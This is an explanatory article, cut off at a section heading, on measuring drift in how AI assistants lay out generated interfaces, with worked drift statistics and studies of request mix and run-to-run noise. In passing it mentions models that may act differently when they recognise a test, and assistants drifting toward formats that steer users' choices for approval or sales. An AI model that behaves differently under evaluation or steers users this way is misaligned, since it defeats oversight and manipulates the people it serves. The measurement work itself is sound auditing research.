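# Measuring drift in presentation format when a language model composes its own interface

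## How AI assistants came to compose their own interfaces

Presentation format is the way an AI assistant shows an answer, as distinct from the information in it. It covers the layout, the order of the parts, the emphasis, any tables or controls, and the structure of the prose. For example, an assistant could present the same three mortgage offers, with the same rates and fees, as a paragraph, as a table sorted by monthly payment, or as three cards with the first twice the size of the others.

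In a generative interface, a model composes the layout and components for each request. Between November 2025 and October 2026, Google and OpenAI both put generative interfaces into their main consumer products. Much of what a design team used to decide once for all users now varies from one answer to the next.

That variation can follow a trend. An assistant's format distribution is the frequency of each format among its answers, and format drift is a change in that distribution over time. Interpreting the distribution requires a stated way of describing formats and a stated mix of requests. For example, more people may ask an assistant to compare phones in the weeks before Christmas. Tables would then become more common even if the assistant handled every request exactly as it had in September, so the increase should not be called drift in the assistant.

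Format is worth tracking because people can choose differently among the same options when the arrangement changes. If developers reward a system for approval or sales, it may therefore drift towards the formats that produce them, without anyone deciding that it should.

### From templates to whole pages

Assistants differ in how much of the format they leave to the model. The most restrictive approach is a fixed menu, in which the system picks one template from a list that designers set in advance. The Google Research paper *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) calls this "Templated UI", in which the model invokes a ready-made widget and fills it with content. Third-party apps inside ChatGPT work in a similar way. Under OpenAI's design guidelines, every app first appears "inline", as a lightweight display above the model's reply, labelled with the app's name and icon.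 A hotel search might return a carousel of hotel cards there.

Markdown, which has been the usual output of chat assistants, leaves more to the model. It is a plain-text notation in which a few symbols mark headings, bold type, lists, tables and blocks of code. A model comparing two phones might write a heading, a five-row table and a closing recommendation in bold, or it might write four paragraphs with no table. Markdown has no way to add a slider or a map, and long answers tend to become what Leviathan and colleagues call a "wall of text".

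A component library gives the model a finite set of interface parts that it may combine freely. OpenAI's Intelligent UI, which arrived in ChatGPT with the GPT-6 models in October 2026, works this way. Hindustan Times, quoting the company, describes a library of components and a compiler that processes the interface while the model is still generating it, so that the answer appears on the screen piece by piece. For TechRadar's *ChatGPT just changed how it works with 'Intelligent UI'*, a reviewer told ChatGPT "I'm 55 and save £500 a month" and asked how much that would come to by retirement. ChatGPT answered with a small calculator that had sliders for retirement age and monthly savings and an adjustable rate of growth. It could have built this from the library's components without anyone at OpenAI having designed a retirement calculator.

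OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 to make such layout decisions, partly by evaluating the model's interfaces for clarity, usefulness and completeness. If interfaces with charts scored higher in those evaluations, the model would probably use charts more often.

Google's counterpart is A2UI, an open protocol through which an AI agent describes an interface to the app that will display it. According to Google Cloud, the agent returns structured data instead of text or web code. This data contains a tree of components (Card, Text, Button, ChoicePicker and so on) and, separately, the values those components display. The app draws only components from a catalog its developers have approved, which prevents a remote agent from inserting its own code. The catalog can be small. Google's tutorial *Frontend Experiences with ADK and A2UI* uses 18 basic components.

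The standard example of A2UI, from Google's *Introducing A2UI*, is a restaurant booking. In text, the booking takes several messages back and forth; with A2UI, the agent composes a form with a date picker, a time selector and a submit button. Google calls its picture of the form "one possible rendering" because the app that displays it controls much of the styling. The same A2UI message can therefore look different in two apps, so anyone tracking its format has to decide whether to record the message or the screen. Version 0.9 of the protocol leaves more of the appearance to the app. According to InfoQ's *Google Releases A2UI v0.9* (2026), agents should use an application's existing design system rather than invent their own components. The protocol is still changing, and the A2UI project page describes it as an early-stage public preview, with version 0.9.1 in production and 1.0 as a release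 candidate.

The loosest arrangement also drops the library, and the model writes a whole web page as code. Google's generative UI, built by Leviathan and colleagues, works this way. Given the prompt "History of time keeping devices", it produced a dark-themed page titled "Chronos: A History of Timekeeping". A vertical timeline, animated as the user scrolled, covered six eras from Egyptian obelisks to atomic clocks, with generated images and callout boxes with labels such as "Key Insight". The prompt did not include a request for a timeline, a dark background or callout boxes. For a prompt requesting an in-depth explanation of fractals, the system produced a page with a fractal dimension calculator and sliders for building a Koch snowflake step by step.

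In practice, the line between a library and free code is not very sharp. Google's *A new era for AI Search* describes Search as "assembling components" such as tables, graphs and simulations, but in the same passage attributes the feature to Gemini's ability to write code, so Google Search may well do some of both. Search Engine Journal (2026) draws a clearer distinction between ChatGPT, which builds its screens from ready-made parts, and Gemini, which writes the code for its interactive tools on the spot.

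### The rollout

Google released its version first. On 18 November 2025, *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025), a post on Google's research blog, announced two experiments in the Gemini app, "dynamic view" and "visual layout". In dynamic view, Gemini designs and codes a custom interactive response to each prompt. Google warned that users might at first see only one of the experiments, so two people asking the same question in the same app could have been seeing output from different systems. On the same day, Google also brought generative UI to AI Mode, the chat-style tab in Google Search, for Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States.

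At its developer conference in May 2026, Google promised to bring generative UI to everyone in Search that summer, free of charge. By 19 August it had launched in AI Mode worldwide in English, and Google's *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search* reported that it had started to appear in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of ordinary search results. For example, a search for "ph scale" could bring up an interactive scale.

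OpenAI followed on 7 October 2026, when it began rolling out Intelligent UI to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The rollout to the Free and Go plans began the next day. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise run on a model named GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go run on GPT-6 Luna. The most intensive reasoning option uses a third model, GPT-6 Astra, and does not support Intelligent UI. Zee News' *No more plain text answers?* adds that the feature is absent from ChatGPT's Work tab and from Voice, and that users can choose a "Simple" layout in the settings. An auditor would need these details because, if a monitor pooled answers from all plans and settings, an influx of new free users could change the format distribution even if neither model's behavior had changed.

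How much generated interfaces have changed what people see is unknown. According to Search Engine Journal, neither Google nor OpenAI has said how many people see one. The public figures cover whole products, with more than a billion monthly users for AI Mode and more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT.

### How Google's system builds a page

Leviathan and colleagues describe the architecture in enough detail to show where a change of format could come from. A language model (Gemini 3 Pro in the version that Google announced) receives the user's prompt and writes a single web page, which the user's browser displays as it stands. The researchers added three things to the model:

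- A server gives access to tools, chiefly image generation and web search. Tool results can go back to the model, which improves quality, or straight to the browser, which saves time.
- A long set of system instructions, text that the developer places ahead of every user's prompt, covers the goal, guidelines for planning, worked examples and technical rules, including rules on formatting.
- A set of post-processors, small programs that run on the finished page, corrects common faults.

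A page can take a minute or two to generate. When waiting time was left out, human raters preferred the finished pages to the usual markdown answer in 82.8 per cent of comparisons, which may explain why a company would accept the delay.

The most useful finding for a study of drift is that a few sentences in the system instructions can restyle pages on quite different subjects. In a small trial, the researchers replaced a short passage headed "Style" with more detailed versions, "Classic" and "Wizard Green", which specified colours, fonts and similar matters. They did not change the model. The pages followed the new style, and so did even elements such as the generated images and icons. The evidence consists of screenshots and the researchers' own observation, with no count of how many pages complied, so it gives little indication of how reliable the effect is. Users do not normally see these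 instructions, and a company could edit them at any time.

Without such a passage, the system selects a style automatically, or the user can influence it in the prompt, according to the announcement by Leviathan and colleagues. The look of the pages then depends more on the model, so replacing the model can change the pages a great deal. On one set of test prompts, 29 per cent of the pages from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash contained errors, compared with none from Gemini 3. An auditor comparing pages from before and after that replacement would find a large difference in format, partly because fewer pages are broken.

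Providers also make some changes without announcing them. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, points out that a provider can alter its batching, numerical precision, safety layers or routing without changing the model's version label. An outside observer who finds drift often cannot tell which of these changes caused it. Detecting drift is easier than explaining it, and for a fixed menu it is close to trivial.

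### Measuring drift with a fixed menu

In this invented example, an assistant uses one of four templates for each answer. An auditor draws 1,000 answers from each of two periods, with the same mix of requests in both, and counts how many use each template. The last three columns show how much each template adds to three standard measures of change.

| Template | First period | Second period | Absolute change in share | Population stability index | Chi-square |
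|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 50% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.022 | 11.1 |
| Bulleted list | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison table | 15% | 25% | 0.10 | 0.051 | 25.0 |
| Product card | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.073 | 36.1 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes, here 0.20 / 2 = 0.10. The sum is halved because any share one template loses is gained by others, so each shift is counted twice. A distance of 0.10 means that at least 10 per cent of the answers would have to switch templates to turn the first distribution into the second. The measure ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no template in common.

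The population stability index gives more weight to changes that are large relative to a template's starting share. It is the sum, over all templates, of the change in share multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old. Paragraphs contribute (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50), about 0.022, and tables contribute (0.25 − 0.15) × ln(0.25/0.15), about 0.051, for a total of about 0.073. Both shares moved by ten points, but tables count for more than twice as much because their share grew by two thirds, while that of paragraphs shrank by a fifth. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, where the index is commonly used, anything under 0.1 counts as little change, but there is no particular reason that threshold should suit an AI assistant's formats. The index can't be calculated if a template has a share of zero in either period, because the ratio is then zero or infinite,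 so analysts usually add a small constant to every share.

Żatuchin recommends the index for detecting drift in the brands that models name. But a drift statistic will produce a plausible-looking number from any data, including the wrong data. According to the same work's correction notice, a drift test in the first version was run on a field that counted occurrences of the word "Research" in each answer.

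Neither measure accounts for sample size, and two samples from an unchanged assistant will always differ a little. The chi-square statistic deals with this by comparing the actual counts with the counts expected if nothing had changed. Pooling the 2,000 answers gives 900 paragraphs, 600 lists, 400 tables and 100 cards, so without drift each period should have about 450, 300, 200 and 50. For every template in each period, one squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. Paragraphs give 50²/450, or 5.6, in each period, and tables give 50²/200, or 12.5. The sum over both periods is about 36.

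The statistic has three degrees of freedom, because the four shares add up to 100 per cent and only three can vary independently. If there is no drift, it averages 3 and passes 7.8 only one time in twenty. A value of 36 would turn up by chance less than once in ten million comparisons. These probabilities hold only if the answers are independent, which is doubtful if the auditor obtained them by sending the same few prompts many times.

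If the auditor had drawn only 100 answers from each period and found the same percentages, the total variation distance would still be 0.10 and the stability index still 0.073, but chi-square would fall to 3.6, an ordinary value for an assistant that has not changed. It therefore makes sense to report one measure of the size of a change alongside a test of whether chance could explain it. These calculations all depend on a list of four templates written in advance, and a model that composes its formats freely has no such list.

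## What a format distribution is when there is no menu

Even a small component library allows far more layouts than an auditor could sample, so the auditor cannot replace the missing list by treating each distinct layout as its own template and counting as before.

### Why counting whole layouts fails

A hypothetical assistant that answers with a sequence of six components, each of which can be any of 20 types, can produce 20⁶, or 64 million, arrangements, before counting differences in colour, size or wording. Twenty is close to the size of the library in Google's A2UI tutorial. *Generative UI as a Production Discipline*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, puts libraries in production at 20 to 40 types, though it gives no data.

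Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 answers in September and 1,000 in October, and every arrangement is equally likely in both months. Each of the million possible pairs of a September answer and an October answer has a 1 in 64 million chance of matching, so the average number of matching pairs is about 0.016. In more than 98 per cent of such audits, the two samples would have no layout in common, and the total variation distance between them would be 1, its maximum, even though there was no drift.

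A real assistant would favour some arrangements, so matches would be more common. But the distance is misleading even when there are far fewer formats. The table gives the average distance between two samples of 1,000 answers from an unchanged assistant whose formats are all equally likely.

| Number of formats | Average distance with no drift |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 |
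| 10,000 | 0.91 |
| 64 million | 1.00 |

In the four-template example, the shift from paragraphs to tables produced a distance of 0.10. With 100 equally likely formats, chance alone produces a distance almost twice as large.

Collecting more answers helps, but not enough. *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) studies how well one can estimate twice the total variation distance from samples. In the worst case, simple counting needs a sample much larger than the number of categories, S, and the best possible method still needs one much larger than S divided by its natural logarithm. For 64 million arrangements, S divided by its logarithm is about 3.6 million, so even an ideal estimator would need many millions of answers from each month.

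Kullback-Leibler divergence, another standard measure, fails more abruptly. It takes the natural logarithm of each format's share in the first distribution divided by its share in the second, and averages these logarithms, weighted by the shares in the first. If a format occurs in the first sample but never in the second, the divergence is infinite because the calculation divides by zero. When the samples do not overlap, this happens for every format in the first sample. The population stability index also breaks down at zero shares because it is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in the two directions.

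The usual remedy is to replace each zero with a small constant, which then largely determines the result. For two samples of 1,000 distinct layouts with none in common, a constant of one in a million gives a divergence of about 6.9, and one in a billion gives about 13.8. Liu, Pillutla and colleagues (2021) point out in *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* that the worst-case squared error of any estimator of this divergence is infinite. They instead use a measure that compares each distribution with mixtures of the two and stays between 0 and 1. This removes the infinities, but the measure still takes its maximum value when two samples have nothing in common.

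Total variation and Kullback-Leibler divergence also don't account for how similar two layouts are. *Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling* (2017) describes this limitation for distributions that do not overlap, where both measures give the same value however far apart the distributions are. If every September layout came back in October with its last two components swapped, the distance could be as large as if the assistant had replaced them all with unrelated layouts.

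### Describing outputs before counting them

The remedy is to describe each output, then count the descriptions. Let φ be the rule that turns an output into a description. The description might be a yes or no for whether the output contains a table, a list of measured features, a vector from an embedding model, or the label of a group of similar layouts. The format distribution is the distribution of φ(output), averaged over the request mix.

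In symbols, let m(x) be the share of requests that are of kind x, and let Y be the assistant's output, which can vary from run to run. The share of answers with description z is

F(z) = Σ m(x) · P(φ(Y) = z | x),

where the sum runs over all kinds of request. P(φ(Y) = z | x) is the probability that the assistant answers a request of kind x with an output that fits description z. Format drift is a change in F between two dates. F can change because the assistant behaves differently, because people send different requests, or because the auditor's own φ has changed. To find drift in the assistant, an auditor has to hold m and φ fixed.

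In the example with six components, a φ that ignores their order reduces the 64 million arrangements to 177,100 descriptions, still too many to estimate how often each occurs. A φ that records only the first component leaves 20 descriptions. If those are equally likely, two samples of 1,000 from an unchanged assistant differ by about 0.08 on average. If φ records only whether there is a table, and a quarter of answers have one, the average difference falls below 0.02. The auditor can then detect fairly small changes in the use of tables, but learns nothing about the rest of the layout.

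Every drift figure is therefore relative to φ. A distance of 0.10 in the choice of first component and a distance of 0.10 in the use of tables are separate findings, and an assistant can show either without the other.

### What a coarse description hides

By the data-processing inequality, whatever rule φ we apply to both distributions, the divergence between the descriptions cannot exceed the divergence between the original outputs (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017, *Fano's inequality for random variables*). This holds for all f-divergences, a family of measures that includes total variation distance, Kullback-Leibler divergence and the chi-square measure (*On Data-Processing and Majorization Inequalities for f-Divergences with Applications*, 2019).

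Under total variation, a coarser φ can hide a change in the outputs but cannot create one, because merging categories lets gains and losses cancel and never makes the total change larger. Suppose that answers with a card above a table rise from 10 to 20 per cent, while answers with the same table above the same card fall from 20 to 10 per cent. If φ records the order, the distance is 0.10. If φ records only that both parts are present, the share is 30 per cent in both periods and the distance is 0.

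*RADE* (2026), a framework for routing requests safely in systems built on language models, contains a clear example of such hiding. Its drift statistic is the probability that two versions of a system choose different outcomes for the same request, such as "answer", "abstain" or "escalate". If both versions answer, the statistic stays at zero even when their answers are completely different, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness separately.

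Averaging can hide drift too. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, made two small open models drift by training them on harmful advice. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven dimensions of alignment did not change, although two of them had clearly shifted. An overall "layout score" for an assistant could fail in the same way.

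A coarse φ loses no information about a change if the ratio between an output's probabilities before and after the change depends only on the output's description, which is the condition given in *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015). For example, an update might make every output with a table 1.4 times as common and reduce all the others by one common factor. A φ that recorded only the presence of a table would then capture the whole change. An auditor can rarely know in advance that an update will take this form.

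The guarantee that φ cannot create changes holds only if φ stays the same, which is doubtful when φ relies on another company's model. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring framework for search and recommendation systems, uses a proprietary language model as its judge and treats a silent replacement of that model as a long-term risk, so it records the judge's identity with every run. An auditor of formats could also reapply φ to the stored reference sample and conclude that φ has changed if the same outputs receive new descriptions.

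The inequality also does not separate format from content. If φ depends partly on subject matter, a change in the outputs' topic can look like a change in their format, which is what the auditor set out to measure.

A finer φ reveals more differences between distributions but needs more data. According to Liu and colleagues, coarse categories make distributions look closer than they are, while small samples make them look further apart because each sample misses formats that the other contains. To balance these errors, they suggest a number of categories on the order of the cube root of the sample size, or roughly 10 categories for 1,000 answers. Doubling the number of categories therefore takes eight times as many answers. The rule comes from an upper bound on the error of one measure and assumes well-chosen categories, so it is only a rough guide for an audit.

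### Is the measure arbitrary?

If every figure depends on φ, an auditor who hopes to find drift could try descriptions until one shows it. A company that wants a clean report could pick a description too coarse to show any. Honest auditors could also disagree.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) contains a good example from outside the field of format. Facchini asked language models whether to invest in a startup, and how much, while varying the founder's name and university. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor, tested a year later, funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who measured only the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk by two thirds.

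The usual reply is that the auditor can fix φ in advance and that others can judge it by its purpose. For example, a regulator who suspects that an assistant is steering people towards certain mortgages should record which offer comes first, how large it appears and whether it is highlighted. A φ that only counts tables would be a poor choice for this, however precise the counts. People can debate the choice of φ using evidence about which features influence decisions, much as they debate which goods belong in a price index.

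Fixing φ in advance still allows exploration. Kaplan picked two dimensions of alignment after seeing which had moved in the preliminary run, but then wrote new questions for them and reported only the results on the new questions. An auditor of formats could similarly choose φ on one set of outputs and measure drift on another. Auditors don't always keep to their plans. Facchini froze an analysis plan before the last wave of data collection, and discloses that the final analysis departed from it, including in the outcome measured.

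The reply deals fairly well with manipulation, but less well with formats the auditor didn't anticipate. A φ written before an assistant could produce sliders would have no category for them. An auditor can add a category for "anything else" and keep the raw outputs, so that someone can later apply a better φ to both old and new outputs. Even then, a finding of "no drift" covers only the features that φ records. The objection has less force against a finding of drift, because if the auditor chose φ beforehand and kept it fixed, the change in those features is real even if another φ would have missed it.

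### When people ask for different things

Even with φ fixed, the format distribution can shift because the mix of requests changes. Suppose, again as an invented example, that 30 per cent of requests in the first period ask for a comparison. The assistant includes a table in 60 per cent of its answers to those requests and in 10 per cent of its other answers, so the overall share of answers with a table is 0.30 × 60 + 0.70 × 10 = 25 per cent. In the second period, the model is unchanged but comparisons make up 50 per cent of requests, so the share rises to 0.50 × 60 + 0.50 × 10 = 35 per cent.

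Demographers have the same problem when they compare death rates in a young population and an old one. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a history of the methods, describes Kitagawa's 1955 solution, which splits the difference between two overall rates into a part due to the rates within each age group and a part due to the age structure. For formats, the part due to the model is the change in the table rate for each kind of request, multiplied by that kind's average share of requests over the two periods and summed over all kinds. The part due to the mix of requests is the change in each kind's share, multiplied by its average table rate and summed in the same way.

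The table below applies this to three versions of the second period. In all three, comparisons rise from 30 to 50 per cent of requests, and the model still uses a table for 10 per cent of other requests.

| Table rate for comparisons in second period | Overall table share in second period | Change due to the mix | Change due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (unchanged) | 35% | +10 points | 0 |
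| 70% | 40% | +11 points | +4 points |
| 40% | 25% | +8 points | −8 points |

The last row is the most worrying for an auditor because the model has become much less likely to use a table in a comparison, yet the overall share of tables has not changed. Looking only at overall traffic can therefore produce a false alarm or miss a real change.

Request mixes change in practice. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared groups of English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They used MAUVE, a score that is lower when groups overlap less. The score averaged 0.54 between prompts from different times and only 0.05 between prompts from different places, so launching an assistant in a new region could change the mix more than several months would.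 WildChat's users agreed to share their data in return for free access, so they may not be typical, and the data predate today's generative interfaces.

### Prompt panels and reweighting

A prompt panel removes the problem because the auditor writes a fixed set of requests and sends them again at each date, which keeps m constant. Facchini's prompt file from September 2026 was byte-for-byte identical to the one from September 2025, and each test of a model involved 5,400 calls.

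*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) introduced UIX, a fixed set of prompts covering many domains and types of request. The study used it to compare generated interfaces with ordinary chat, but an auditor could send the same prompts every month. Leviathan and colleagues released their own system's outputs for future comparisons, which could serve as a small reference sample.

The alternative is to keep the real requests and reweight them. The auditor sorts live traffic into types, finds the format distribution within each type, and combines the results using a standard mix that never changes. Epidemiologists call this direct standardisation. *A General formulation for standardization of rates* (2008) discusses its use in cancer statistics, where analysts apply each year's age-specific rates to the age distribution of the year 2000. In the first row of the table above, applying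 the second period's table rates to the original mix gives 25 per cent, so the apparent drift disappears. In the second row it gives 28 per cent, a rise of three points. (The table shows four because it uses the average of the two mixes.)

Reweighting by type doesn't correct for changes in the mix of requests within a type. Suppose the assistant uses a table in 40 per cent of comparisons between two products and 80 per cent of comparisons between five. If the two kinds are equally common, the overall rate for comparisons is 60 per cent. If five-product comparisons grow to three quarters of the total, the rate rises to 70 per cent, as in the second row, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Finer types help, but each contains fewer answers. If comparisons fell to 1 per cent of a sample of 1,000, ten answers would have to represent 30 per cent of the standard mix.

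Reweighting also requires access to live traffic, which outside auditors seldom have. A subtler difficulty is that the format may affect the mix of requests. When ChatGPT shows a savings calculator with sliders, a user may have less reason to ask what would happen at a different retirement age. The mix would then change partly because of the assistant's own behavior.

A panel is open to outsiders and avoids these problems, but it can go stale. *GPF-LIVENEWS* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) warns that fixed public prompts can leak into model development, so that a test comes to measure familiarity with its prompts. It builds its prompts from fresh BBC and Reuters stories instead. Every model receives the same stories, so models can be compared fairly, but a comparison between dates also reflects changes in the news. *RADE* suggests testing each update on both a persistent set of requests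 and a fresh one. That seems sensible for formats too. The persistent set would measure change, and the fresh set would check whether that change extends to new requests.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Kaplan found that answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others, but could not rule the problem out. A format panel is probably less exposed to this problem, because a request to compare two phones looks much more ordinary than a question about whether a model would accept being shut down.

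Personalisation is harder to deal with. *Maru* (2026) presents a generative interface that carries each user's preferred structure from one session to the next. In its user study, approval fell from 74 to 61 per cent across sessions, compared with a fall from 71 to 33 per cent for a system without this feature, so companies have a good reason to build it. Users created 97 per cent of their rules through normal use rather than by editing settings, and they ended up with distinct types of layout. A panel sent from a blank account would show none of this personalisation. An auditor could set up accounts with fixed invented histories, but they would cover only a few of the possible users.

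Screen size raises a similar problem. Three cards that sit side by side on a laptop may form a column on a phone, where the first card fills the screen. If the panel runs only on a laptop, it cannot detect a change that affects only phones. The auditor can repeat the panel at several screen widths, which takes more runs, or they can treat width as part of the request and give each width a fixed share of the mix.

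A panel and reweighted traffic are both meant to show how the assistant behaves, while the unadjusted distribution shows what people see. If the concern is that more people are seeing a certain format, a ten-point rise matters even when it comes entirely from a change in the traffic mix. It makes sense to report the unadjusted figure as well, and to state separately how much of the change comes from the mix.

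### Run-to-run variation

Even with a fixed φ and a fixed panel, two sets of outputs will differ, because a model's output is partly random. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts 20 or 30 times to two small models. Temperature is the setting that controls randomness. When it was zero, the number of distinct answers averaged 24 per cent of the number of runs for one model and 9 per cent for the other. At 0.7, almost every answer was distinct. This was a small study by one author, and it compared wording rather than layout. Layouts may well vary less, since two answers can differ in every sentence and still contain the same table.

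Run-to-run variation is part of the format distribution, and only a change in the underlying probabilities is drift. Nicholson uses "drift" for both. If an assistant uses a table for a request 60 per cent of the time, the probability that only one of two answers has a table is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. An auditor who sent each prompt once a month and counted how often the format differed from the previous month, as in the *RADE* statistic, would find a "drift" of 48 per cent in an unchanged model. The auditor should send each prompt several times at each date and compare the shares of answers with tables.

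Kaplan's method checks for this directly with a null test, which takes two independent samples from the same model and confirms that the measured difference is zero, apart from noise. The method then applies changes of known strength to find the smallest shift it can detect. When it finds no difference, the method also estimates how large a change it could have missed. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the models rather than the AI judge, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. For a simple format φ that a program computes directly, such as a count of table columns, there is no judge, and the model's own variation is usually the main source of noise.

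Haque and colleagues instead subtract the noise. They measure the distance between answers to prompts that name different social groups, subtract the average distance between repeated answers to the same prompt, and set any negative result to zero. A drift monitor could compare dates in the same way, but setting negative results to zero would be a mistake. It would remove the chance results below zero and keep those above, so an unchanged assistant would show a little drift on average.

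Two samples from the same afternoon may also understate ordinary variation, so Facchini repeated the test after five weeks. GPT-4.1's preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations over a year and was 0.38 five weeks later, so the yearly change was about ten times the short-term one. The two changes were about equal for the preference for female founders, and Facchini does not rule out ordinary variation there. GPT-5.6 Sol was much less steady, with its preference for elite universities moving from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single test. If a monitor compared only one day in September with one day in October, such instability could easily look like drift.

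### Where drift comes from

Drift that survives these checks could have started in any of several parts of the system:

- **The model.** A provider may retrain or replace it. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in companies, gives the illustration of a travel assistant with instructions to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced model update, it sometimes fails to do so. No error appears, although the order of the options has changed.
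- **The system instructions.** Leviathan and colleagues restyled whole pages by editing one short passage.
- **The component library.** If developers add a chart component, the model can start using charts the same day. If they remove the carousel, something else has to take its place.
- **The renderer.** This is the software that draws the interface on the screen, and a new version can change spacing, size or emphasis without any change in the model's output. Many systems also check the output before drawing it and show a fallback if it is invalid, as tianpan.co describes. A stricter check would make the fallback more common.

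Facchini distinguishes two kinds of drift. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it delivers that model, for instance through its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. Changes to the instructions, library or renderer around an unchanged model would also count as version drift. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. For example, from 8 October 2026 Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

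Version drift can be large even when the model name stays the same. Anthropic says its model names from the Claude 4.6 generation are fixed snapshots and that changes in the surrounding software produce only "minor differences". But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that, under one of these names and with reasoning set to low, the model reasoned before answering in 59 per cent of runs in one period and in none in a later one. An auditor should therefore record how much the model reasons as well as which model it is, since either could affect the layout.

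As Facchini acknowledges, nobody can distinguish version drift from a silent replacement of the model by looking at the outputs alone. Providers' announcements don't help much, because notice periods ranged from none to six months, and in the two cases Facchini could check, the provider had not kept to its own notice period.

An outside auditor can still narrow down the cause if the system sends a structured message to a separate renderer, as A2UI does. The auditor applies one φ to the message and another to the finished screen. If the screens drift while the messages stay the same, the renderer is the likely cause, provided the first φ covers everything in the message that affects the screen. A company can go further and run the panel on all four combinations of old and new model and old and new instructions. *AI Assurance* recommends isolating the variables this way whenever the model and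 instructions change at once.

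## Describing a format by features that can be counted

A format descriptor is a named property of an output's format that a program can compute, such as the number of columns in a table. A list of descriptors can serve as the rule φ, since it turns each output into a row of numbers. An auditor can compute descriptors from the text, the tree of components, the finished screen, the controls, and the way an answer treats the options it presents. *UA-Radar* (2023), a study of how browser identity affects web pages, similarly uses separate measures for the screenshot, the element tree, the text, and the scripts and styles.

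In an invented example, a student asks an assistant which of three laptops to buy for university. The answer opens with a heading and a 40-word paragraph with one phrase in bold. Three cards follow in a row, each with a picture, a name and a price. The first card is twice as wide as the others. A table then compares price, battery life and weight. The answer ends with a choice of three warranties, with "No extra cover" preselected, and a button that places the order.

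### Text markup

Markup is the easiest level to measure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a standard markdown parser to record whether a response contains headings, lists, and bold or italic type. It added search patterns for bulleted lines that the parser misses, and also counted lists and emphasis per 100 words so that long answers don't look more heavily formatted just because of their length. A program can count table rows and columns from the same parsed text, and find emoji by their character codes.

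The counting rules affect the numbers. Qiu and colleagues count only the words in prose, excluding tables and code. If the text on the cards is also excluded, the laptop answer has 2.5 bold phrases per 100 words. If its table and cards held another 60 words and the auditor counted them, the figure would be 1.0.

Even crude counts can distinguish models. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced everything in the responses except the markup with "xxx" and found that each model had a distinctive distribution of markup. Claude, for example, wrote many responses with no bold type or headings.

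The counts also partly agree with human judgments of format. Qiu and colleagues asked annotators to rate how similar in form the two responses in each of 90 pairs were. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59 with whether the responses matched in list use, 0.41 with similarity in length, and 0.39 with whether they matched in heading use.

The same study followed five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026. The average difference between families in list use fell by 40 per cent, while the difference in length grew by 32 per cent. The study shows that format habits change between releases, but not why, because the models' sizes and architectures also changed.

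### The tree of components

An interface is usually a tree of nested components. An A2UI message contains such a tree, and a browser builds one for every web page. In the laptop answer, the page holds six components: the heading, the paragraph, the row of cards, the table, the warranty picker and the button. The row holds three cards with three parts each, and the picker holds three choices. If the table counts as one component, the tree has 22 nodes on four levels, and nodes that contain others have 3.5 children on average. An auditor can record these numbers and a count of each component type.

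Tree edit distance measures how far apart two trees are. It is the minimum total cost of the edits that turn one tree into the other, where each edit inserts, deletes or relabels a node. As *ASSESS* (2025), a framework for comparing formal statements, explains, the children of a deleted node move up to its parent and keep their order. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-BiEval*, charge 1 for every edit and convert the distance to a similarity between 0 and 1:

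similarity = 1 − TED(T₁, T₂) / max(|T₁|, |T₂|),

where |T| is the number of nodes in tree T. Removing the pictures from the three laptop cards takes three deletions, which gives a similarity of 1 − 3/22, or 0.86. Deleting the row that holds the cards costs only 1, for a similarity of 0.95, but the cards would then run down the page instead of sitting side by side. Swapping the first two laptops costs nothing if the labels record only component types, because every card has the same structure.

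*Object Aligner* (2026), a scoring method for structured data, criticises such distances for using uniform, hand-set weights that ignore which fields matter. An auditor could give important edits more weight, but would then have to decide how many missing pictures count as much as one change in a laptop's position.

Tree edit distance compares two outputs, so to score a single output, the auditor can measure its distance from a fixed reference layout. The calculation is also slow for large pages. *Automatic Wrapper Adaptation by Tree Edit Distance Matching* (2011) cites a fast algorithm whose running time grows as n³ log n, where n is the number of nodes, so a page with ten times as many nodes takes more than a thousand times as long. *SFTM* (2020) proposes a faster matching method for web pages and tests it on the home pages of popular sites with up to half of their elements altered.

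### The finished screen

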